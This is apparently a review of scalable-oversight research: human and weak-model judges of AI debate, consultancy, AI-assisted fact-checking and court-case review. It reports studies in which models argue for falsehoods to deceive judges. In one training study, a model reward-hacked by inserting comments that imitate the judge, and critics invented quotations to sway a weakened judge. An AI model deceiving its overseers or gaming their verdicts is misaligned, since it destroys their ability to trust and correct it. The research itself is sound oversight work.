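Judges may also need some minimum level of ability before debate helps them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes this idea to a 2019 paper by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell and calls for experiments to test whether people meet that threshold. The researchers in the story experiments could assume that their judges read well enough, but no one can assume that a layperson understands enough mathematics to judge a debate about a proof.

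All these judges also read full transcripts of free-form debates, whereas the theorems reduce a debate to one small disputed step. Khan and colleagues consider full transcripts useful enough already. Michael and colleagues worry that on some questions the debaters' best strategies will produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, like the obfuscated arguments in earlier work. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

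### Non-programmers judging code

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to test a skill gap directly. They hired five people who could not program but had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. The judges saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the code would produce. They could read all of the code and use a search engine. In debates, two models argued for the two outputs. In consultancies, one model argued for a single output, which was wrong half the time. The researchers reasoned that if people who could not program reached high accuracy this way, human experts might be able to supervise systems that understand things no person does.

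The researchers ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies on four questions, and then dropped the project. In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about easy programming exercises and could not argue competently for a wrong output. The researchers then switched to harder questions and to Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Claude refused to help whenever its instructions hinted at lying, so they removed those hints. They also gave the models a step-by-step record of the code running, and had another copy of Claude alter the dishonest debater's record so that it led to the wrong output. The models still made obvious mistakes, and on the harder questions the honest debater made them too.

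Judges did so well in consultancy that the researchers no longer considered the test valid. The experiment was meant to imitate an expert who can fool the judge. If a lone model arguing for a falsehood can't deceive someone who has never programmed, an opponent has little deception to expose, and a high score in debate wouldn't show how judges would do against more capable liars. The judge may have noticed a clumsy argument without understanding the code. In early trials, when the researchers gave honest and dishonest models different instructions, the two sides had differed visibly in style and formatting.

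The researchers did not regard the pilots as evidence against debate. The pilots are not evidence for it either, and with four questions each they would have been too small to measure accuracy well even if the models had lied skilfully. They are useful for showing that a fair test of a skill gap requires a model that has mastered the subject and will defend a falsehood convincingly. Models have since become far better programmers, so the first requirement is much easier to meet. The second conflicts with how AI companies train their products, but the researchers thought the companies might meet it with internal models that had not been trained to refuse.

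The judges also made little use of the search engine, visiting fewer than one website on average. A more determined judge could have asked both debaters what to look up to check their claims. That might have turned part of the skill gap back into an information gap, for instance when the debaters disagreed about what a particular command does.

### Judges who already have a view

Judges in the story experiments had no reason to favour either answer, but people often already have opinions on questions about the real world. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to assess factual claims about subjects such as COVID-19. Each judge talked either to two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or to a single adviser. The advisers could refer to evidence, but judges could not look at the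 underlying scientific articles, so they had no equivalent of a verified quotation.

Debate outperformed consultancy by 4–10%, and human judges reached 70.1% accuracy. The gain was up to 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who more often started out wrong. The results are clearest for COVID-19. The conference paper's abstract also reports an advantage on climate claims, but according to another version of the paper, only model judges assessed those claims.

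Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, came closer to testing judges who don't know the subject. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. They recruited 507 people online for five experiments and arranged the groups so that about half the judges in each began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person judged one debate. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of at most 100 words each, and the judge chose between two specific statements before and after reading the debate.

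Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But with about a hundred people in each experiment, judges guessing at random would score 57.6% or more nearly one time in ten. The debate group also started unusually low, so some of its improvement may be regression to the mean. In another group, which answered a question about a related statement after the debate, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

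Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues took the majority vote of small groups, accuracy after the debate was 62.5%, and it rose to 65.3% when they gave confident judges more weight. Accuracy did not improve when judges discussed the debate among themselves, with 63.0% right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Judges' confidence predicted accuracy less well here than in the story experiments. Only 27.6% of judgments in Carro and colleagues' experiment had at least 85% confidence, and a quarter of those were wrong. The same kind of filter kept about two-thirds of the questions in Khan and colleagues' experiment, with an error rate of 6%. The kind of gap may not explain the whole difference, since Khan's judges had weeks of practice while Carro's saw one debate each, and half of Carro's judges began with a false belief by design. Still, the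 large gains from debate have so far come from experiments in which the judge could read verified pieces of the answer.

Carro and colleagues worried that two debaters trained to be truthful would end up arguing for the same position in different words, so they required each debater to argue in line with a broader true or false view of the topic.

### What debate should have to beat

Most of these studies compare debate with consultancy, so their conclusions depend on what consultancy represents. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the model may be deliberately misleading its judge. Having the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time also means that a judge who learns nothing scores 50%, as in debate.

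The consultant was assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would get exactly half the answers right, however knowledgeable the consultant was. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. But debate outperformed consultancy in experiments with this 50% error rate, and a good model answering honestly is wrong far less often. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) doubt that these experiments generalise to other oversight methods. They propose measuring how much each method rewards a model for telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

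Consultancy also differs from debate in two ways, since the judge hears only one side and nobody rebuts it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated these differences in an experiment with model judges by adding "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a case for each answer but the two sides don't respond to each other. According to Recchia and colleagues, this was the strongest alternative to debate in that experiment. Some of debate's lead over ordinary consultancy may therefore come just from hearing both sides.

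Simply accepting a good model's answers is a much harder standard to beat. In Khan and colleagues' study, a model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, while people judging debates between models reached 88%. In Carro and colleagues' study, five commercial models asked directly, without a debate, chose the right statement 85% to 93% of the time. Even GPT-4o, a much older model than the debaters, scored 86%. A person who accepted its answers would have done far better than the human judges did after reading a debate.

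Supporters can fairly reply that debate is meant for models nobody has reason to trust. The models in these comparisons had no incentive to mislead, and deferring to a model fails completely if it lies whenever lying benefits it. Deference also lets through every mistake the model makes, including systematic ones. So the kinds of errors that get through matter as well as overall accuracy.

If a model gives 90 right answers out of 100, and a judge reaches the correct verdict 84% of the time whether the model is right or wrong, the judge would catch about eight of the ten wrong answers but reject about 14 right ones. Relying on the judge's verdicts alone would lower accuracy from 90% to 84%. But an expert who then reviewed only the rejected answers would see about 23 instead of 100, and fewer than two mistakes would get through. With a judge who is right only 57.6% of the time, as people were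 after Carro and colleagues' debates, the expert would have to review about 44 answers, and about four of the ten mistakes would still get through.

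## Experiments with people who question a model or receive its evidence

A judge can question a single model or look through the evidence it has collected, instead of hearing a debate. In most experiments with these simpler methods, people do better with the model's help than without it. They seldom do clearly better than the model alone, and their chances of doing so depend on knowing or noticing things the model misses.

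### Chatting with an unreliable model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early sandwiching experiment with encouraging results. People chatted with an unreliable model while answering questions from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge in many subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long texts that participants had limited time to read. On both tests, people who used the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. Participants described cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues thought this had helped them.

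Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 four-choice questions right, while a person knows 20 answers and guesses the others. Alone, the person would get about 40 right. If the person answers the 20 they know and copies the model on the other 80, they would get about 76, provided the model is equally accurate on both groups of questions. That beats either of them alone, although the person hasn't evaluated anything the model wrote. With a model that gets 98 right, the same strategy would add less than half a point to the model's score, and nothing if the model already knew everything the person knew.

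The length of the conversations fits this explanation. Participants who answered an MMLU question correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had exposed many of the model's errors, longer conversations might have led to better answers. This doesn't prove that the questioning was useless, because hard questions probably produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues also did not find this pattern for QuALITY, where people may have contributed something other than factual knowledge.

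Recchia and colleagues wanted to see what happens when people can't rely on their own knowledge, so they chose subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an artificial language. Each of the 192 participants answered one two-choice question from each subject. They could question a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked but could not look anything up. When the researchers tested the model, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually right. The instructions suggested techniques from Bowman's experiment, such as restarting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself.

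Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Across the experiment, participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but they missed about 100 of the 576 it got right.

Some of those 72 successes did not depend on good judgement. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 had given the wrong answer earlier but supported the right one during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Skilful questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the model's errors. It would probably expose fewer in a model that was consistently wrong or could lie without contradicting itself.

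The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions. Only one person's approach raised the model's accuracy by nearly ten percentage points, from 75% to 84.9%. This participant had held unusually long conversations, which seem to have helped by giving the model more chances to reconsider. Reconsidering can improve the answers, but it doesn't help the person tell which ones are wrong.

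Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They were less inclined than the other participants to move towards the model's preferred answer, and they were right significantly more often when that answer was wrong. This is some evidence that reading both arguments protects people from a model's mistakes, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, too small a difference to establish an advantage. Participants who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers. The others trusted the model more, which helped them because it was usually right.

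### Research that strengthens a mistaken belief

Participants may have needed more than seven minutes per question, and access to outside sources, to find errors. For a second study, Recchia and colleagues therefore hired 106 freelancers, who each researched 48 questions for about 20 minutes apiece and earned at least $840. Before researching each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and again 75% of the answers were right. This arrangement is called open consultancy, because the model argues for its own answer instead of one the experimenter assigns.

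Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, it suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options. Freelancers who received the questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. They spent about 16 hours each on research and scored roughly the same as if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

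Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but the spread suggests that some people are much better than others at researching an unfamiliar field without specialist help.

Online research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They suggest that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. The researchers offered the second of two groups a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but online research still made that group more confident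 in wrong answers.

Contract law shows how this could happen. Suppose a buyer posts a letter on Tuesday accepting a seller's offer. On Wednesday the buyer receives the seller's withdrawal of the offer, and on Thursday the seller receives the buyer's letter. A model's answer is that there is no contract, because a seller can withdraw an offer at any time before the buyer accepts it. A layperson can confirm that rule with a search. But in many common-law countries, an acceptance sent by post normally takes effect when the buyer posts it, so the contract existed from Tuesday. A contract lawyer would think of this second rule immediately, but nothing in the model's answer would prompt a layperson to look for it.

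Better suggestions might have helped, since specialists who reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it had got wrong thought only 28 of the 72 were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the version published in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to the simple methods they tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight more broadly. They also knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

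### Sending people the cases where AI is unsure

Earlier research on people working with AI found similar problems. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone, though the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear difference. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

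One way to use this finding is to let AI decide the cases it handles better and give people the rest. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach, which they call hybridisation, by fact-checking 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. A typical sentence might say that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. The researchers used raters recruited online, not selected for skill in fact-checking, to judge whether each sentence was accurate.

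The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations and explains its verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as a measure of the AI's confidence, which was a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters was right 80.6% of the time, although an appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the same vote. On the 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Letting the raters decide these sentences by majority vote adds about 30 correct verdicts, which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

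People did better still when they could see the AI's search results and chosen quotations but not its verdict. In a later experiment of this kind, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, or about 237. That was nearly 70 more than the AI got right, and it brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

This arrangement saves a lot of human judgement because people look at only 15% of the sentences, but it also means they never see many of the AI's mistakes. Of about 236 mistakes, about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences, and the other 125 or so were in sentences about which the AI was confident. Even if people judged every uncertain sentence perfectly, overall accuracy could not rise above about 93.5%.

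Systematic errors are especially likely to escape human review. If the AI relies on the same misleading website in nearly every run, its runs will agree, its confidence will be high, and no person will see the sentence. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain could be smaller on new material.

### Why evidence helped more than verdicts

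Jain and colleagues ran ten parallel experiments, each with about 72 participants, to find out what to show raters. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement. Raters who saw two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate, were right 64.9% of the time. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and many raters may have ignored the reports because there was a lot to read.

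Raters who saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and evidence were more accurate than unassisted raters when the verdict was right (86% compared with 71.3%). When the verdict was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than unassisted raters, who were right 61.5% of the time. Seeing only the quotations and search results helped raters less when the AI was right (79.3% accuracy) but did no harm when it was wrong (64.0%).

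Raters who see the AI's verdict can accept it without weighing the sources, and on these sentences the verdict was wrong about four times in ten. Raters who see only quotations have to reach their own conclusion from them. The quotations may also be accurate and relevant even when the AI misinterprets them, so raters can still use them to get the right answer.

When the AI's verdict was wrong, showing it alone did not cause a statistically significant drop in people's accuracy, but adding either a confidence score or the AI's reasoning and evidence did. Perhaps both additions made the verdict seem better founded, although the experiments did not test why. The confidence scores on these sentences were low and fairly accurate, and the screen warned people that the AI could be misleading, but they still trusted it too much. Offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did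 not fix this.

Every form of help increased the time people spent on each sentence, perhaps because they were reading the sources. The saving in human time came entirely from sending people fewer sentences.

The benefits of help also disappeared as the raters improved. In a later round with the same pool of workers, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 uncertain sentences, it was 74.1%. The AI's quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing its full output with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Practised raters could probably find much of the evidence themselves. Following the AI was also more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because the raters were now right much more often than it was on these sentences.

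Practice also makes the 91.3% result harder to interpret. The researchers had opened that experiment to people who had taken part in earlier ones, so some of its raters were more experienced than those in the first round. In the later round, hybridisation reached 90.3% with raters who had no help and 90.5% with raters who saw the evidence. Much of the earlier gain may have come from practice. That is encouraging for training ordinary raters to do a narrow task, but it weakens the case that AI assistance made up for their lack of skill.

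People may also have a better chance of improving on AI in fact-checking than in other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI outperformed people by an average of 19 percentage points across its datasets, and by 23.9 points on GPQA Diamond. On a subset of questions used to test combinations of people and AI, people with the most successful form of assistance scored 38.3%, barely above the AI's 37.7%.

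### Reviewing court cases

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant the plaintiff's request for a default judgment. The main trial court in Los Angeles sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests in debt collection cases each year. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment to a company that buys debts. The audit found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before receiving a judgment.

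They worked with judges and court attorneys to design an assistant that searches the case files, which average about 55 pages, and recommends whether to find each requirement satisfied. It supports each recommendation with quotations or tables from the original documents. A reviewer can open the relevant page and see the passage highlighted.

In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each after 80 minutes of training. Students with the assistant judged the requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it and took 25.9% less time. The benefits were largest when students had to search many pages for a fact. Accuracy on the date of the debtor's last payment, which determines whether the company sued too late, rose from 78% to 88%. Neither the gain in accuracy nor the time saved was statistically significant for the chain of companies that had owned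 the debt, which takes more reasoning to judge.

The assistant alone was right 87% of the time on the payment date, so it accounts for nearly all of that improvement. Students who used it slightly outperformed it on six of the seven requirements, but these differences were not statistically significant. They caught most of its mistakes, but in a few cases per requirement they accepted a wrong recommendation where students without the assistant had reached the right answer.

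Showing verdicts worked better here than in Google DeepMind's study, probably because the assistant was right much more often. Its accuracy ranged from 87% to 98% across the requirements, whereas DeepMind's raters saw verdicts on sentences that the AI had found difficult. Legal reviewers could also often check a recommendation against a single highlighted passage, while a fact-checker may have to decide whether a source is trustworthy and whether it settles the question.

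Few cases were defective, so the evidence on catching them is limited. In 18 cases, the company requested more than its original complaint allowed. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these, and students without it caught 11. Only six cases had a defective chain of ownership, and both groups caught half of them. Missing one of these is serious because the defect should prevent the judgment altogether.

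This trial is good evidence that assistance can save trained reviewers time. Reviewing 30,000 cases a year at four minutes each takes 2,000 hours, so a saving of 25.9% would free about 500 hours. Court attorneys may save less, since they already work much faster than the students, who had up to ten minutes per case. The trial is less informative about how much expertise a reviewer needs. Law students are a reasonable stand-in for the clerks who the court is considering for this work, but nobody without legal training took part. Students without the assistant already rejected more defective cases than the court had, and the researchers think the extra time and an explicit checklist, which legal specialists had written, may have helped.

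### The case for keeping people as judges

Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026 and co-founded Sampura Research with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. The nonprofit has about $11 million in funding and pledges from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. Its first goal is to build better judges of AI behaviour by combining people and AI, for example by asking a person to decide the cases where the AI is unsure. It also plans a leaderboard that compares these combinations with people alone and AI alone.

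In Jain's earlier research, combining people with AI had an advantage so small that it discouraged some colleagues. Sampura's founders think researchers have given up on human judges too early, partly because models are cheaper to experiment with and partly because many researchers expect people to contribute less as AI improves. Jain also argues that a model is less likely to learn to exploit weaknesses in its oversight if people take part from the beginning. The founders still accept that AI may be the best judge of AI.

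Jain and colleagues had already given several reasons for keeping people involved. AI systems have uneven abilities, so people may continue to notice errors that the systems miss. A model that learns to fool an AI judge may still fail to fool a person. People's values change, and an AI can't settle what they want in a new situation without consulting them. Finally, an AI judge might sabotage the process, and society has much more experience in deciding when to trust people than when to trust AI.

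Only some of these reasons require expertise. A patient doesn't need medical training to say which side effects they would accept. But a person checking a medical analysis for sabotage has to understand enough to notice that something is wrong. If they accept whatever the AI judge concludes, they add no independent check.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, questions the plan to compare judges using general benchmarks. She points out that regulators test a drug for a particular illness and dose rather than approving it as safe for everything. The experiments on people and AI support her concern, since the same kind of help can improve performance on one task and worsen it on another.

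### The labour behind the correct answers

Any such comparison needs questions with known answers, and in most of these studies trained people supplied those answers. Bowman and colleagues used the answer keys of existing tests. For their first study, Recchia and colleagues took law and surgery questions from published study materials. Software generated the Lojban sentences and determined which were grammatical, so nobody had to judge them.

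Their second study took more work. The researchers reworded 36 law and surgery questions so that participants couldn't find the answers online, and specialists checked that each question still had a clear answer. One Lojban expert wrote another 12 questions, and a second verified them.

In DeepMind's study, three trained fact-checkers judged every sentence, making 5,754 judgements in total. Another trained group wrote the examples used to teach the AI to check facts. Sophie Bridgers, who co-led the research, describes the study in her talk *Scalable Oversight* as a kind of sandwiching, in which the AI is better at the task than ordinary raters but worse than expert fact-checkers.

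Worledge and colleagues had three law students annotate each of their 188 cases. Each annotation took an average of 14.1 minutes, for a total of about 133 hours. This doesn't include the time that a practising lawyer spent training the students or that judges and court attorneys spent on the guidelines. A court could recover those hours quickly if the assistant worked as well in practice as in the trial. The court would need more expert time whenever the law changed or the assistant had to handle another type of case.

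Jain and colleagues expect this kind of research to become harder as AI improves, because experts will find it more difficult to give answers that are reliably better than the AI's. They think there may already be no good way to get such answers in some areas, such as moral reasoning.

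## Experiments with weaker AI models in place of human judges

Many experiments on AI-assisted oversight now replace human judges with a weaker AI model. This model judges the work of a stronger one, and researchers compare its verdicts with known answers. A judge that can't solve a problem sometimes benefits from a critic's help, apparently because it can check the critic's claims. These results are weaker evidence about human judges, because a weak model differs from a layperson in ways that affect judging.

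Researchers use models as judges mainly because models are cheap and fast. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from models, well over 100 times as many as from people. Training a model through debate requires a new verdict for every attempt it makes, which would be very expensive to get from people. Models also let researchers control the gap between judge and debaters by choosing a smaller judge, hiding a text from it or limiting how long it can reason. The method assumes that a weak model judging a strong one resembles a person judging a system that knows more than any expert.

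### Debate compared with answering alone

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad test of this kind. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about two-choice questions from nine datasets, and four models, three of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro, acted as judges. For some questions, only the debaters could read the relevant article, while for others, including those in mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

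Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did not always beat letting the judge answer alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though judges did best when they were given the article to read. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did better without it, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. As in the experiments with people, the gains from debate were clearest when the judge lacked information that the debaters had.

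Kenton and colleagues also had a model argue for the answer it chose. When the model argued alone, it convinced the judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued against it, the judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. This could be worthwhile in training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

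### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps some judges and not others. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a problem. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The judge could see the whole problem in both conditions.

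The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375.

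| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99%, 98% |
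| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped the first three judges, mostly by stopping them from approving wrong solutions, and made no significant difference to the other two. Elasky and colleagues explain the difference by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, since otherwise it has nothing to add. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them isn't enough, because the stronger model met that condition in all five pairs.

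The judge must also check the critic's claims itself rather than only weigh them against the proposer's. Suppose the critic says that a program crashes when it receives an empty list. The judge needs to follow the code with an empty list and see what happens, not just summarise both positions and pick one. The two judges that gained nothing did much less checking of their own when they were given a critique.

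Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show which one mattered more. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of these conditions from those of the models' general ability.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic's first message accounted for the whole gain, and later rebuttals changed almost nothing. In a comment on the team's post, a researcher objected that this was a more elaborate way of grading rather than adversarial debate. The critic could agree with the proposer and did not have to defend a falsehood. The team accepts that its version is not adversarial and plans to test adversarial debate in training.

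That post adds results for mathematics, where debate beat consultancy partly because consultancy, in which the judge hears the proposer defend its work, made the judge worse. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, about the same after debates (0.746), and 0.682 after consultancies. On code and puzzles, the three successful judges did clearly better with a critic than with the solution alone.

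### What the judge's minimum ability implies for non-experts

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the judge has a minimum level of ability, which varies by subject. Their weaker judges made basic arithmetic mistakes even when they did try to check an argument.

This minimum can be well below the ability needed to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight but became a much better judge with a critic's help. A critic can propose a different rule or point to a square that doesn't fit, and the judge can test either against the grids. On code, however, only the best programmer of the three judges benefited. A non-expert may therefore be able to judge work they couldn't produce, as long as they can test the objections to it. Someone who can't follow code has no way to test the claim about the empty list, unless software runs the program for them.

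The less a judge knows, the more a good critic can help, but the harder it is for the judge to check the critic. A judge who can't check could still do well by always adopting the critic's verdict, but the critic would then be making the decisions.

Something similar may have happened even in the successful pairs, where the judges' scores were within three points of the critics'. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make most of their mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping".

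If so, the quality of oversight depends on the critic, and someone has to establish how reliable the critic is. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to compare the critic with the judge on the kind of task they intend to oversee before relying on debate. In programming, tests can provide the correct answers for this comparison, but in medicine or law, experts would usually have to provide them.

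### Training a model against a weak judge

When a judge's verdicts are used as a training reward, the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Sudhir and colleagues' agent score difference, which measures how far a method rewards truth over deception, is meant to capture this risk. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in actual training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts replace people's preferences. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in those verdicts.

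The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged whether the trained model's final answers were correct and did not change during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

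Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did this in about 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic and earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed about as reliable as before. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. That stability matters most in fields without known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

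The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The limit's drawback is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. With a critic, this judge became unreliable much faster than the normal judge did. Letting the solver answer the critic made the weakened judge more reliable, and the model in training became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

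The arguments were less reassuring. When the solver could not reply, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and these tactics easily swayed the weakened judge. When the solver could reply, it also made accusations and wrote in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics, which the researchers regard as tentative good news.

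### Why the weakest judges gained nothing in one study and most in another

Elasky and colleagues found that the weakest judges did not benefit from debate and that rebuttals did not help, while Kenton and colleagues found that a weakened judge gained most from a rebuttal. The critics' behavior probably explains the difference. Elasky's critics were not trained to win and could agree with a correct solution, so a rebuttal had little to correct. Kenton's critics had learned to bluff, and the solver could use its rebuttal to expose the bluff.

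The judges were also weak in different ways. Qwen3-4B had room to reason but made basic mistakes. The weakened Flash-Lite kept its usual knowledge but had no room to reason, so it was more like a rushed expert than a layperson with plenty of time. If the comparison holds for people, more rounds might save a knowledgeable judge some time, but they wouldn't make up for missing knowledge.

The weakened judge gained the most, but it started from a lower level and remained easier to fool. In both studies, a more capable judge gave better oversight.

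### Mistakes that models share

In all of Elasky's pairs, the judge and critic came from the same developer, and in Kenton's training experiment both were versions of Gemini. A critic that makes the same error as the judge can't point it out. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. An AI judge therefore tends to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It underrates stronger models, because it rejects their correct answers to questions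 it would have got wrong.

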